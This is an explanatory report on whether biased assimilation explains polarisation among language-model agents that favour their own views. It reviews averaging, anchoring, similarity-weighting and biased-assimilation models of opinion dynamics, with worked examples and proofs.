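# Does biased assimilation predict polarisation among AI agents that favour their own views?

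## The question and the terms it needs

Opinion dynamics studies how opinions in a group change as its members hear one another. Its models represent each person's opinion as a number and use a rule to update it based on the opinions that person hears. Repeating the rule shows whether the group ends in agreement, in lasting disagreement, or further apart than it began. Researchers now apply these models to groups of AI agents that answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own.

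Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, ran a small example of such a group. Three agents built on the same language model received a list of symptoms. Each first worked alone, ranking the five diseases it considered most likely and giving each a probability. In each of five more rounds, an agent received the question again, its own last answer and one other agent's last answer, with a prompt to reconsider. Suppose one agent had put 0.7 on COVID and then read that another agent had put 0.3 on it. It could stay at 0.7, settle somewhere in between, or climb to 0.8. The group's final probabilities depend on which of these the agents tend to do in each round.

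### What an agent is and what it reads

An agent here is a language model together with its context, the text it receives before it answers. *Physics of Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a model that, in each round, draws an answer given a fixed persona, the question and the messages the agent has received. The model's parameters do not change during the discussion, and the agent's previous answer reaches it only as more text, usually marked as its own. An agent's weight on its own view is therefore a summary of how its next answer depends on its previous answer and those of its peers, not a separate setting inside the agent.

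Experiments differ widely in what they put into an agent's context. In the debates of *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents first answer independently, then keep their whole dialogue history and see every other agent's full last response, including the explanation. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committee members write a reply, a label for how far they agreed with the peer, a chosen answer and a statement of their position, but passed only the reply on to the others. In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) let agents exchange only probabilities.

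The experimenter may also supply the opening opinion. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) wrote a percentage into the chat record as if the model had already given it, then added a message from "another participant" with a different percentage. An experimenter can use this method to test any pair of opinions, including ones the model would never have reached on its own.

Most of these experiments update synchronously, meaning all agents revise their opinions at once, based on the previous round's opinions. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025) note in *Opinion Dynamics*, a survey of the models, that updating a few agents at a time instead can change the outcome.

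### Turning text into an opinion

In this report, an opinion is a number from 0 to 1 that gives an agent's support for a claim. The simplest way to get this number is to ask the agent for a probability, but the answer may depend on how the question phrases the claim. Imel and Qi tested this by presenting the same situation twice, once with a claim and once with its opposite. In the second version, they replaced every probability p in the prompt with 1 − p. The two answers should sum to one. For the small model Qwen3-4B, across 2,304 agent states from a running simulation, they summed to 1.18 on average. Such an agent leans towards whichever version of the claim it is shown, and in a network the error becomes part of what its neighbours read in the next round.

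A second method looks at the probabilities behind the words. Before a model writes a digit, it assigns a probability to every digit it might write. Dhayalkar asked for a two-digit percentage and took the average over all hundred possible answers, each weighted by its probability:

$$x = \sum_{n=0}^{99} P(n)\,\frac{n}{99}$$

Here $P(n)$ is the probability that the model writes the number $n$. It equals the probability of the first digit times the probability of the second digit given the first. Dividing by 99 puts the result on the scale from 0 to 1.

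A model with probability 0.6 on "80" and 0.4 on "70" thus has an opinion of about 0.77. The method removes the randomness of sampling, and a repeated measurement matched the first to within 0.005. It requires access to the probabilities, which the makers of the largest models often withhold. Dhayalkar's models had 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters.

Token probabilities can also support different conclusions depending on what the model is asked. Qian found that once a committee member had stated an answer, the probability of that answer stayed near its maximum even after a peer pushed back. When the same requests instead asked the model Qwen3.8-27B to rate its own earlier written position, its support for the reasoning behind the answer weakened after pushback, with the most likely rating falling from complete agreement to mostly agreeing in 46 of 55 cases.

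When agents write freely, a separate model can score the text. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents discuss topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. A second model scored every message from −3 (against) to 3 (for), and the researchers rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1. They took each agent's average score over the last ten rounds as its final opinion, to reduce noise from the scorer. *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (2023) used a classifier to score the text and checked it against human ratings.

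A scorer has to rate an agent's stance on the claim rather than its agreement with a peer's message, because the two can differ. In Qian's committees, 71 to 96% of replies were labelled "strongly agree" under a friendly instruction and 10 to 19% under a hostile one, yet members' final answers matched their first ones in over 90% of comparisons.

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) uses a fourth method, a six-item questionnaire with three items worded in the opposite direction to the other three. If an agent tends to agree with anything, the effects on its score cancel out, which guards against the kind of error that Imel and Qi measured.

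### The averaging rule

Most of the theory starts from a rule that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. In each round an agent's new opinion is a weighted average of its own current opinion and those of its peers:

$$x_i(t+1) = w_{ii}\,x_i(t) + \sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is the opinion of agent i in round t, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight agent i gives to agent j. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights sum to one. The term $w_{ii}$ is the self-weight.

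Yazici and colleagues wrote such weights into their agents' instructions, telling "self-confident" agents to put 80% on their own previous opinion and "open-minded" agents 60%, with the rest shared equally among their neighbours. If an agent's opinion is 0.9 and its neighbours average 0.3, the rule moves a self-confident agent to 0.78 and an open-minded one to 0.66. Whether a language model follows such an instruction has to be tested.

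### Four ways to favour one's own view

In the models, "agents weigh their peers by their own prior" can mean at least four assumptions, which lead to different results.

Self-weight is the fixed share an agent gives to its current opinion, which can move over time. An agent with a high self-weight therefore changes slowly but gives no special weight to the opinion it started with.

Anchoring supplies that attachment. In the model of Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, each round mixes the usual average with the agent's opening opinion:

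$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i\,[\text{weighted average}] + (1-\lambda_i)\,x_i(0)$$

The smaller $\lambda_i$ is, the harder the pull back. Their literature calls this stubbornness.

Under similarity weighting, the weight an agent gives a peer depends on how close their opinions are. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reviews "bounded confidence" models, in which an agent averages only over peers whose opinions are within a set distance of its own. Homophily, which is easy to confuse with similarity weighting, means that like-minded agents are more often connected, whatever weight they give to the messages that reach them.

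Biased assimilation is the tendency of people with strong views to accept confirming findings at face value and examine disconfirming ones critically, so that mixed evidence leaves them more extreme. The psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper described it in 1979. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, turned it into an update rule. They treat a peer's opinion of 0.6 as 0.6 of support for a claim and 0.4 against it, and an agent who favours the claim gives the supporting part extra weight relative to the opposing part. A bias parameter b sets how much extra weight, and when b = 0 the rule reduces to DeGroot's average. Similarity weighting, by contrast, raises or lowers the weight of the whole message.

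The literature does not separate these ideas as neatly. Starnini and colleagues list biased assimilation among the psychological motives for similarity weighting, but also treat it as a mechanism of polarisation in its own right. The idea also applies more loosely to agents that exchange only numbers, because they have no arguments to scrutinise. Dandekar and colleagues' rule can still describe how such agents revise their numbers, but the psychological explanation behind it fits better when peers give reasons.

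This example shows how much the four can differ. An agent started at 0.9, is now at 0.7, and reads two peers at 0.6 and 0.2.

| Rule | Setting in this example | Next opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | equal weight on all three opinions | 0.50 |
| Self-weight | 0.8 on itself, 0.1 on each peer | 0.64 |
| Anchoring | half plain average, half opening opinion | 0.70 |
| Similarity weighting | ignores peers more than 0.3 away | 0.65 |
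| Biased assimilation | b = 2, equal base weights | 0.73 |

Because the settings are arbitrary, the directions in which the agent can move matter more than the exact values. Under self-weight or similarity weighting, the agent can fall slowly or stay still but cannot rise, because it averages 0.7 with smaller numbers. A stronger anchor could raise it, but never above its opening 0.9. Biased assimilation raises the agent even though both peers are below it, and further rounds would move it above 0.9 if the peers stayed where they are.

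### Two meanings of "prior"

The word "prior" is also ambiguous. It can mean the agent's opening opinion, whether the agent formed it or an experimenter assigned it, or it can mean the model default, the position a language model tends towards on a topic because of its training. Human groups have no close counterpart to the model default, because people are not copies of one another. Agents are often copies of the same model and therefore share its default.

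Pokharel and Dantu make the distinction explicit in their equation. With one neighbour j, and writing $m_i$ for what they call the hidden anchor, it reads:

$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + \alpha\,[x_j(t)-x_i(t)] + \beta_i\,[m_i - x_i(t)]$$

The second term pulls the agent towards its neighbour and the third pulls it towards $m_i$. If $m_i$ is the agent's initial opinion, the equation is the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Pokharel and Dantu instead estimate $m_i$ from how the agents' opinions changed, and attribute it to what the language model learned in training. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) fits a similar bias term, separate from the classical mechanisms, that depends on the model and the topic.

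The two priors can have opposite effects on a group. Suppose two copies of a model have a default of 0.9 on some claim and are assigned opening opinions of 0.2 and 0.8. A strong pull towards the opening opinions keeps the copies apart, while a strong pull towards the default brings both to about 0.9, which an observer might mistake for persuasion. Something similar happened in the discussions of Bitcoin that Yazici and colleagues staged, where groups that began with a large majority in favour could still end up against. If agents form their own first answers, the two priors will often be close together, and the experiment will then have little power to distinguish their effects.

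### Consensus, disagreement, polarisation

Consensus means that all opinions end at the same value, or in practice within a small tolerance. Persistent disagreement means that they settle at different values, whether the gaps are smaller or larger than at the start. Polarisation means that opinions end further apart than they began, so it can overlap with persistent disagreement.

This use of "polarisation" follows Dandekar and colleagues, who define it as something a process does, not a state a group is in. Others define it by the final state. Dhayalkar, for example, counts a simulated population as polarised if more than 20% of its agents end below 0.33 and more than 20% end above 0.67. A population that starts with half its agents at 0.1 and half at 0.9 is polarised by that test if the halves end at 0.2 and 0.8, even though they have moved closer together. Psychologists also use "group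 polarization" for a whole group shifting towards one extreme. In this report, a group whose members all end at 1 has reached consensus.

"Further apart" still needs a measure. Dandekar and colleagues mainly use the network disagreement index, which adds up squared differences over connected pairs, each multiplied by the weight of the connection:

$$\eta = \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{connected}} w_{ij}\,(x_i-x_j)^2$$

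Their alternative, the global disagreement index, covers all pairs, connected or not:

$$\gamma = \sum_{i<j}(x_i-x_j)^2$$

For a group of fixed size, γ rises and falls with the standard deviation that many experiments report.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose four agents are connected in a line, A–B–C–D, and every connection has weight 1. A stays at 0 and D at 1, whatever they read. B and C start at 0.5, and in each round each takes the average of its two neighbours. After one round B is at 0.25 and C at 0.75. The sum of squared differences over connected pairs has fallen from 0.5 to 0.375, while the sum over all pairs has risen from 2.0 to 2.5. B and C eventually settle at one third and two thirds, where the sums are about 0.33 and 2.22, so the first is still below its starting value and the second above. The process therefore reduced disagreement by the first measure,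 since agents are on the whole closer to those they read, but polarised the group by the second.

Dandekar and colleagues also consider two dense camps with few links between them, where the connected-pairs measure stays small however far apart the camps are. The two measures agree when every agent reads all the others and weights them equally, as in many small debates. The choice of measure matters for larger and sparser networks.

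### The question

Dandekar and colleagues prove that two camps of like-minded individuals polarise if biased assimilation is strong enough, and that weaker bias leads to persistent disagreement or consensus. If language-model agents start with different opinions and each favours its own, do their opinions end further apart than they began, by a stated measure? If so, is it because each agent gives more weight to support for its current view than to evidence against it?

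The second half is hard to settle because different causes can produce the same movement. A natural test is to measure what Dhayalkar calls the realised weight, the distance an agent moved towards a peer divided by the gap between them. An agent at 0.8 that reads 0.4 and moves to 0.7 has a realised weight of 0.25. If it moves to 0.84 instead, the weight is −0.1, which no rule that averages the two opinions can produce. Biased assimilation can, but so can an anchor at 0.9, or a model default of 0.9 that would have drawn the agent upwards with no peer present. To isolate the effect of the default, Dhayalkar also asked each model to reconsider its estimate without showing it a peer's answer.

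## What repeated averaging predicts when agents favour themselves

Under self-weight and anchoring, an agent's next opinion is a weighted average whose weights stay the same from round to round, so we can derive the group's final opinions without simulating them.

### Self-weight and the speed of agreement

Suppose two agents start at 0.7 and 0.3 and read each other every round, each with a self-weight of 0.8. After one round the first is at 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 and the second is at 0.38. The gap has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.24. Every round multiplies it by the same factor of 0.6, so after five rounds it is about 0.03. For a self-weight of w the factor is 2w − 1, so even at w = 0.95 the gap loses a tenth of its size each round. It stays open only at w = 1, when the agents ignore each other.

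If both agents have a self-weight of 0 and update at the same time, they swap opinions for ever. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), opinions always settle if every agent gives its own opinion some positive weight. They then settle on a single value, whatever the opening opinions, if and only if at least one agent's opinion can reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries. The size of the weights does not change this result. An average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers in it, so the highest opinion in the group can never rise and the lowest can never fall. If at least one agent's opinion can reach all the others, the gap between the highest and lowest closes.

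Self-weight also affects which opinion the group agrees on. Suppose the agent at 0.7 has a self-weight of 0.8 and the agent at 0.3 has a self-weight of 0.6, like the self-confident and open-minded agents of Yazici and colleagues. Under repeated averaging, they agree on about 0.57 instead of 0.5, because the first agent's initial opinion gets two thirds of the weight. A confident agent pulls the consensus towards its own view, but the group still reaches consensus.

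### Homophily

Homophily slows agreement between camps much as self-weight slows it between single agents. Golub and Jackson (2008), in *How Homophily Affects Learning and Diffusion in Networks*, describe a person with nine friends of her own type and one of another. Only 10% of the influence on her comes from outside her type, so agreement across types is slow. Doubling her friends to eighteen and two does not speed it up, because the outside share is still 10%. If two equal camps consist entirely of such people, the gap between the camps' averages shrinks to 80% of its previous size each round, as it would for two single agents with a self-weight of 0.9. Golub and Jackson also ran the averaging process on more than eighty real high-school friendship networks, and the time to convergence depended on homophily as they had predicted.

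Dandekar and colleagues show that disagreement cannot grow on the way to slow agreement if ties are symmetric, meaning that each connected pair has a tie strength that is the same in both directions. Each agent averages its own and its neighbours' opinions in proportion to these strengths. They prove (Theorem 2) that the network disagreement index η, the weighted sum of squared differences in opinion over connected pairs, never rises from one round to the next. This holds for any tie strengths and any opinions, even in the most segregated network.

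If agents updated one at a time, the result would be easy to see. An agent that moves towards the average of its neighbours reduces the squared differences on its own ties and leaves all other ties alone. When everyone moves at once, though, two agents may each move towards where the other used to be and pass each other. To bound this effect, Dandekar and colleagues write η as $x^\top L x$, where L is a matrix built from the tie strengths. One round of averaging is then $x(t+1) = x(t) - D L\,x(t)$. The diagonal matrix D holds, for each agent, one divided by the total strength it gives to itself and its neighbours. The change in disagreement over the round is

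$$\eta(t+1)-\eta(t) = -2\,\lVert y\rVert^2 + y^\top D^{1/2} L D^{1/2} y, \qquad y = D^{1/2} L\,x(t)$$

The first term is the reduction from moving towards neighbours, and the second is the increase from moving simultaneously. They prove that the second term is at most $2\lVert y\rVert^2$, so it can cancel the reduction but never outweigh it. The two terms cancel exactly for the two agents that swap places for ever.

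### Anchoring to the opening opinion

Models that always end in agreement can't explain why many real groups stay divided. In the 1960s, the psychologist Robert Abelson found that his own models kept producing consensus. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* recounts that he asked "what on earth one must assume" to get two lasting clusters of opinion instead.

Friedkin and Johnsen's answer was anchoring. Let $\tau_i$ be the anchoring strength of agent i, which is $1-\lambda_i$ in the update rule given earlier. The weighted average in that rule includes the agent's own current opinion, so an agent can have self-weight and an anchor at the same time. For the whole group, let W be the matrix of weights and T the diagonal matrix of anchoring strengths. At equilibrium another round changes nothing, so $x^* = (I-T)W x^* + T x(0)$, and solving for $x^*$ gives

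$$x^* = \bigl(I-(I-T)W\bigr)^{-1}\,T\,x(0)$$

Opinions converge to this equilibrium if every agent either has an anchor or is influenced, directly or through others, by an agent that has one. The inverse equals the infinite sum $I + (I-T)W + [(I-T)W]^2 + \dots$. Boudourides (2026), in *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks*, interprets this as a sum over paths. Each successive term adds the influence of the anchored opinions after one more step through the network, and that influence weakens with each step.

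Now give each of the two agents an anchoring strength of 0.2 and keep the self-weight at 0.8. The next gap is 0.8 × 0.6 times the current gap, plus 0.2 times the opening gap of 0.4:

$$g(t+1) = 0.48\,g(t) + 0.08$$

The gap goes from 0.4 to 0.27, then 0.21, and settles at 0.08/0.52, or about 0.15, with the agents near 0.58 and 0.42. The anchored pair also settles faster than the unanchored one, because its distance from the final gap is multiplied by 0.48 each round rather than 0.6. Boudourides notes more generally that strong attachment to opening opinions can speed up settling, so a group whose opinions stop changing early may still be far from agreement.

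Once there is an anchor, self-weight affects the final gap as well as the speed:

| Self-weight of both agents | Rounds until the gap is below 0.01, no anchoring | Final gap, anchoring 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 36 | 0.29 |
| 0.99 | 183 | 0.37 |
| 1 | never | 0.40 |

A high self-weight reduces the peer's influence in every round but does not reduce the anchor's. The final gap therefore approaches the opening gap of 0.4 but never exceeds it.

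Friedkin and Johnsen's original theory set each agent's anchoring strength equal to its self-weight. With a self-weight of 0.8, anchoring strength is also 0.8, and the two agents end near 0.68 and 0.32. Whether "self-confident" agents can disagree for ever therefore depends on whether they favour their initial opinions or only their previous ones. An instruction to put 80% weight on one's previous opinion, like the one Yazici and colleagues wrote, specifies only self-weight.

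### Persistent disagreement inside the opening range

Anchoring prevents consensus when agents are anchored to different opening opinions. If all agents reached the same value, any anchored agent that started at a different value would move back towards its opening opinion in the next round, breaking the consensus. In the version of the model that *Towards Consensus* (2022) uses, with symmetric ties and equally strong anchors for all agents, opinions end at one value only if they all started at that value.

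With anchoring, too, opinions stay within their opening range. In the first round an agent averages only opening opinions, so its new opinion lies between the lowest and the highest of them. In every later round it averages numbers already in that range. The equilibrium therefore lies there too, as Wang, Swartling Sennhed and colleagues (2026) state in *Intransigence or compromise* for networks in which every agent can influence every other. An agent may become more extreme than it began if it reads more extreme peers, but it cannot pass the most extreme opening opinion in the group. The argument requires each agent's anchor to be its opening opinion. Anchors elsewhere, like the hidden ones that Pokharel and Dantu estimated for language models, can draw a whole group out of its opening range.

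The disagreement also lasts only as long as the anchors stay fixed. Wang and colleagues study a series of discussions in which each agent's final opinion in one discussion becomes its opening opinion, and so its anchor, in the next. In their example, five agents open at 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, each weights everyone equally, and the anchoring strength is 0.1. Each discussion ends in disagreement, yet over the series the group converges on 0.2, the average of the opening opinions. For the pair at 0.7 and 0.3, each discussion would multiply the gap by about 0.38, leaving a gap of about 0.02 after three discussions. An AI agent that sees only its latest answer, and not its first, might re-anchor in this way.

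### Why symmetric anchoring cannot raise disagreement

The range argument limits the most extreme opinions but leaves open whether disagreement between connected agents could grow inside the range. When ties are symmetric, a short argument shows that it cannot. The equilibrium is the set of opinions that minimises

$$F(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{connected}} w_{ij}(x_i-x_j)^2 + \sum_i k_i\,(x_i-x_i(0))^2$$

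Here $w_{ij}$ is again a tie strength. The number $k_i$ measures how strongly agent i holds to its opening opinion, and equals $\tau_i/(1-\tau_i)$ times the total strength the agent gives to itself and its neighbours. Setting the derivative of F to zero for each agent gives

$$k_i\,(x_i-x_i(0)) + \sum_j w_{ij}\,(x_i-x_j) = 0$$

which is the equilibrium condition of the Friedkin-Johnsen model with its terms rearranged.

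At the opening opinions, the second sum in F is zero, so F equals the opening disagreement. At equilibrium F is no larger, and part of it comes from the distance agents have moved from their opening opinions. Disagreement is therefore at most the opening amount, and strictly less if any anchored agent has moved. In the two-agent example, with a tie of strength 1, F falls from 0.16 to about 0.06, of which 0.024 is disagreement.

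*How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?* (Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren, 2012) analyses a version of the model without self-weight, in which each agent minimises a penalty that grows with its distance from its own opening opinion and from its neighbours' opinions. With symmetric ties, the total penalty at equilibrium is at most 9/8 of the lowest possible total. Agents compromise somewhat too little because each ignores how its own movement reduces its neighbours' penalties.

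Bindel and colleagues also point out that the equilibrium no longer minimises such a sum when influence runs one way. Yet Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics of opinion polarization*, state that the Friedkin-Johnsen model never raises disagreement between connected agents in any network. A small example shows that this claim is too strong. Suppose an immovable agent stays at 1, and a follower with no anchor starts at 0.5 and reads only that agent. Two listeners also start at 0.5, read only the follower, and have an anchoring strength of 0.9. The follower ends at 1 and the listeners at 0.55. The sum of squared differences between each reader and the agent it reads rises from 0.25 to about 0.41, because the follower joins the immovable agent but moves away from both listeners. One-way influence can therefore polarise a group by this measure even when every agent is only averaging.

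### Disagreement over all pairs

The all-pairs measure γ can rise even with symmetric ties. It rose mildly in the previous section's four-agent line, and it can rise more when moderates each listen to a different extremist. *Disagreement and Polarization in Two-Party Social Networks* (2019) analyses networks of this kind, with one leader fixed at 0, another fixed at 1, and followers who average the opinions they read. Suppose two followers start at 0.5, and each reads a different leader and no one else. Each ends at its leader's opinion. Disagreement over connected pairs falls from 0.5 to zero, while disagreement over all pairs doubles from 2.0 to 4.0. If the followers also read each other, with a tie a tenth as strong as their tie to their leader, they end at about 0.08 and 0.92, and the all-pairs sum still reaches 3.4.

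This group has polarised by the all-pairs measure, although no agent gives supporting evidence more weight than opposing evidence. A growing standard deviation in a sparse network is therefore weak evidence of biased assimilation. Biondi and colleagues trace the effect to unequal influence. If every agent's opening opinion carries the same total weight in the group's final opinions, averaging cannot raise the all-pairs measure. In the example, only the leaders' opening opinions carry any weight.

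Dandekar and colleagues prove that the all-pairs measure never rises when any subset of agents meets and each member moves the same fraction of the way to the subset's average. It also cannot rise when every agent reads all the others and weights them equally, because the two measures are then the same up to a constant and Theorem 2 covers both, whatever self-weight each agent has. Many small debates between language models have this all-to-all form, which makes them a cleaner test, because if opinions end further apart than they began, fixed self-weight cannot be the explanation.

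### One immovable agent

An immovable agent has a self-weight of 1, or equivalently an anchoring strength of 1. If a group has only one such agent, its opinion can reach all the others, and none of the others is anchored, the group ends in complete agreement with it. Once the group has settled, each agent's opinion, other than the immovable agent's, must equal the average of the opinions it reads. The agents furthest from the immovable agent's opinion can therefore only be reading opinions that are just as far away. The same is true of the agents they read, and so on along the chain to the immovable agent, whose distance is zero, so the greatest distance must also be zero. The number of other agents affects how long this takes but not the outcome.

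Two immovable agents with different opinions make consensus impossible, and the unanchored agents settle between those two opinions. An unanchored agent that gives equal weight to itself and to each immovable agent ends up exactly halfway between them.

Anchoring keeps an agent from being drawn all the way to an immovable agent's opinion. If the agent at 0.7 is immovable and the agent at 0.3 has a self-weight of 0.8 but no anchor, the second agent ends at 0.7. With an anchoring strength of 0.2, it stops at about 0.48. Biondi and colleagues give an example with all three types of agent, on a scale from −1 to 1. An unanchored agent starts at 0, a half-anchored one at 0.31 and an immovable one at 1, and each gives equal weight to the other two. The unanchored agent ends at 0.80 and the half-anchored one at 0.61.

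A leader's influence also depends on reading no one else. In an example from Bindel and colleagues, the leader stays at 1, and any number of followers start at 0 and give equal weight to the leader's current opinion and their own starting opinion. The followers end at 1/2. If the leader starts reading just one follower, giving equal weight to that follower's current opinion and its own starting opinion, the leader ends at 2/3 and all the followers end at 1/3.

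An agent can determine a group's final opinion without being completely immovable. *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents* (2016) shows that an unanchored agent's opening opinion has no effect on the final result if influence from any anchored agent reaches it, even a weakly anchored one. If only the first agent in the earlier pair (opinions of 0.7 and 0.3, self-weights of 0.8) has an anchor, with a strength of 0.05, both agents eventually settle at 0.7. They first move towards each other, reaching about 0.55 and 0.53 after ten rounds, which looks like a compromise. They then drift upwards together, reaching 0.68 after a hundred rounds. An experiment that ran for five or ten rounds would miss most of that drift.

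## When the weight depends on agreement

Unlike self-weight and anchoring, similarity weighting and biased assimilation use weights that change as opinions change. Of the latter two, only biased assimilation, which weights support and opposition separately, can move opinions outside the range they started in.

### Similarity weighting

The standard example is the rule of Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence*. In each round an agent averages its own opinion with those of all peers within a distance ε, called the confidence bound:

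$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{1}{|I_i|}\sum_{j\in I_i} x_j(t), \qquad I_i = \{\,j : |x_i(t)-x_j(t)|\le \varepsilon\,\}$$

Two agents at 0.7 and 0.3 meet at 0.5 after one round if the bound is 0.5, but they ignore each other and stay where they are if the bound is 0.3.

Larger groups can split into several clusters whose members agree with each other and ignore everyone else. According to Starnini and colleagues, a large population with evenly spread initial opinions reaches consensus once the bound exceeds about 0.2, provided the number of neighbours per agent grows with the population. If that number stays fixed, the threshold is 0.5. The transition is irregular, and raising the bound slightly can sometimes split a population that would otherwise have agreed.

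Some versions replace the sharp cut-off with a weight that falls gradually as a peer's distance increases. If the weight never reaches zero, distant peers still have a little influence. A connected group whose members give some weight to their own views then eventually agrees, as it would under plain averaging, so lasting clusters require agents to ignore some peers completely.

Each of these updates is still an average, so opinions stay in their opening range, but disagreement between connected agents can grow. Suppose three agents are connected in a line, with opinions of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 and a bound of 0.3. The first two move to 0.45 and the third stays at 0.9. The sum of squared differences over connected pairs rises from 0.17 to about 0.20, because the middle agent has moved away from the third, which it ignores because their opinions differ by more than the bound.

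Dandekar and colleagues overlook this possibility in a smooth rule of their own. They call it "surprising validators", after the idea that people take unwelcome evidence more seriously when it comes from someone like them. It multiplies peer j's weight by

$$p_{ij} = x_i^{\,b}\,x_j + (1-x_i)^{b}(1-x_j)$$

They argue that the connected-pairs measure can only fall, because the rule is DeGroot's average with changed weights. But the measure still uses the original weights, so it can rise. For example, when b = 2, an agent at 0.3 with no self-weight reads two immovable agents at 0 and 1. Their weights are multiplied by 0.49 and 0.09, so the agent moves to about 0.16, and the sum of squared differences rises from 0.58 to 0.74.

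### The biased-assimilation rule

In the main model of Dandekar and colleagues, an agent hears every peer but discounts whatever goes against its current view. Let $s_i$ be the sum of the peers' opinions, each multiplied by the strength of the tie, and let $d_i$ be the sum of those tie strengths. Then $s_i$ is the total support for the claim that agent i hears, and $d_i - s_i$ is the total opposition. The agent multiplies the support by $x_i^{\,b}$ and the opposition by $(1-x_i)^b$:

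$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{w_{ii}\,x_i + x_i^{\,b}\,s_i}{w_{ii} + x_i^{\,b}\,s_i + (1-x_i)^{b}\,(d_i-s_i)}$$

All opinions on the right-hand side are from round t. The term $w_{ii}$ is a strength, like that of a tie, and when b = 0 the agent's self-weight is $w_{ii}/(w_{ii}+d_i)$. The rule has no anchoring, so an agent favours its current view rather than its initial one.

An agent at 0.7 with b = 1 and no self-weight reads one peer at 0.4. It weights the peer's 0.4 of support by 0.7, giving 0.28, and the 0.6 of opposition by 0.3, giving 0.18. Its next opinion is 0.28/(0.28 + 0.18), or about 0.61, whereas an unbiased agent would adopt 0.4.

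The bias also makes an agent with some self-weight change its opinion more slowly, because both multipliers are below 1. At an opinion of 0.5 with b = 2, each multiplier is 0.25, so peers have a quarter of the weight they would have without bias, even though the agent favours neither side. In a short experiment, such an agent could look like one with a high self-weight.

### Why self-weight drops out

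Dividing $x_i(t+1)$ by $1-x_i(t+1)$ turns the rule into one about odds:

$$\frac{x_i(t+1)}{1-x_i(t+1)} = \frac{x_i}{1-x_i}\cdot\frac{w_{ii} + x_i^{\,b-1}s_i}{w_{ii} + (1-x_i)^{b-1}(d_i-s_i)}$$

The opinion stays still when the second fraction equals 1, that is, when

$$x_i^{\,b-1}s_i = (1-x_i)^{b-1}(d_i-s_i)$$

The term $w_{ii}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Self-weight therefore cannot create, remove or shift a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1. It can change how far an agent moves in a given round, but not in which direction.

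In a network, self-weight can still affect which fixed point the group reaches. Suppose two agents at 0.7 and 0.2 read each other with b = 1. Without self-weight, both move to about 0.37 and then to 0. If the agent at 0.7 has a very high self-weight, it barely moves at first, the other rises past 0.5, and both end at 1.

### The log-odds form

Without self-weight, the rule becomes linear in log-odds. Let $\ell_i = \ln\frac{x_i}{1-x_i}$, which is 0 at an opinion of 0.5, about 0.85 at 0.7 and −0.85 at 0.3, and grows without limit towards the extremes. Let $m_i = s_i/d_i$ be the mean opinion of the agent's peers. Setting $w_{ii}=0$ and taking logarithms of the odds equation gives

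$$\ell_i(t+1) = b\,\ell_i(t) + \ln\frac{m_i(t)}{1-m_i(t)}$$

An agent's new log-odds are b times its previous log-odds plus the log-odds of its peers' mean opinion. The weights sum to 1 + b instead of one, as they would in an average, so opinions can move outside their initial range.

The simplest case is a group whose members all hold the same opinion. Each round multiplies the log-odds of that opinion by 1 + b, so with b = 0.3, a group that starts at 0.6 passes 0.99 within ten rounds. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamics of Opinions with Social Biases*, prove more generally that for any b above zero, if all opening opinions lie on the same side of 0.5, even if they differ, every agent ends at the extreme on that side. The result also holds when influence runs one way or the network changes over time, as long as no agent stays without neighbours for too long.

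When b = 1, the formula has the form of Bayes' rule, under which new log-odds equal old log-odds plus the weight of the evidence. The agent treats its peers' mean opinion as new evidence, independent of everything it already knew. That may be reasonable in the first round, if the peers formed their opinions separately. But the agent does the same in the second round, when the peers' opinions already reflect its own influence and the evidence it counted before. A unanimous group at 0.6 therefore moves to 0.69, 0.84 and 0.96 over three rounds without receiving any new evidence.

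Dandekar and colleagues also describe the b = 1 case with urns of red and blue balls, where an agent's opinion is the share of red balls in its urn. The agent draws a ball from its own urn and inspects one from a peer's. If the colours match, it adds a ball of that colour to its urn and discards one at random. Otherwise it changes nothing. An agent with mostly red balls is therefore more likely to match a peer's red ball than a blue one.

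The agent keeps only part of its previous log-odds when b is below 1, but when b is above 1 it amplifies them even if its peers are neutral.

### One agent in a fixed environment

Theorem 1 of Dandekar and colleagues concerns a single agent whose sources, such as news media, never change. Let s be the sources' average opinion, strictly between 0 and 1. The agent's log-odds have a fixed point at $\frac{1}{1-b}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, which as an opinion is

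$$\hat{x} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)^{1/(1-b)}}$$

Without self-weight, each round multiplies the agent's log-odds distance from the fixed point $\hat{x}$ by b. If b is below 1, the distance shrinks and the agent ends at $\hat{x}$ wherever it began. If b is above 1, the distance grows, so an agent that starts above $\hat{x}$ goes to 1 and one that starts below it goes to 0. Self-weight changes how fast the agent moves, but not the fixed point or the direction.

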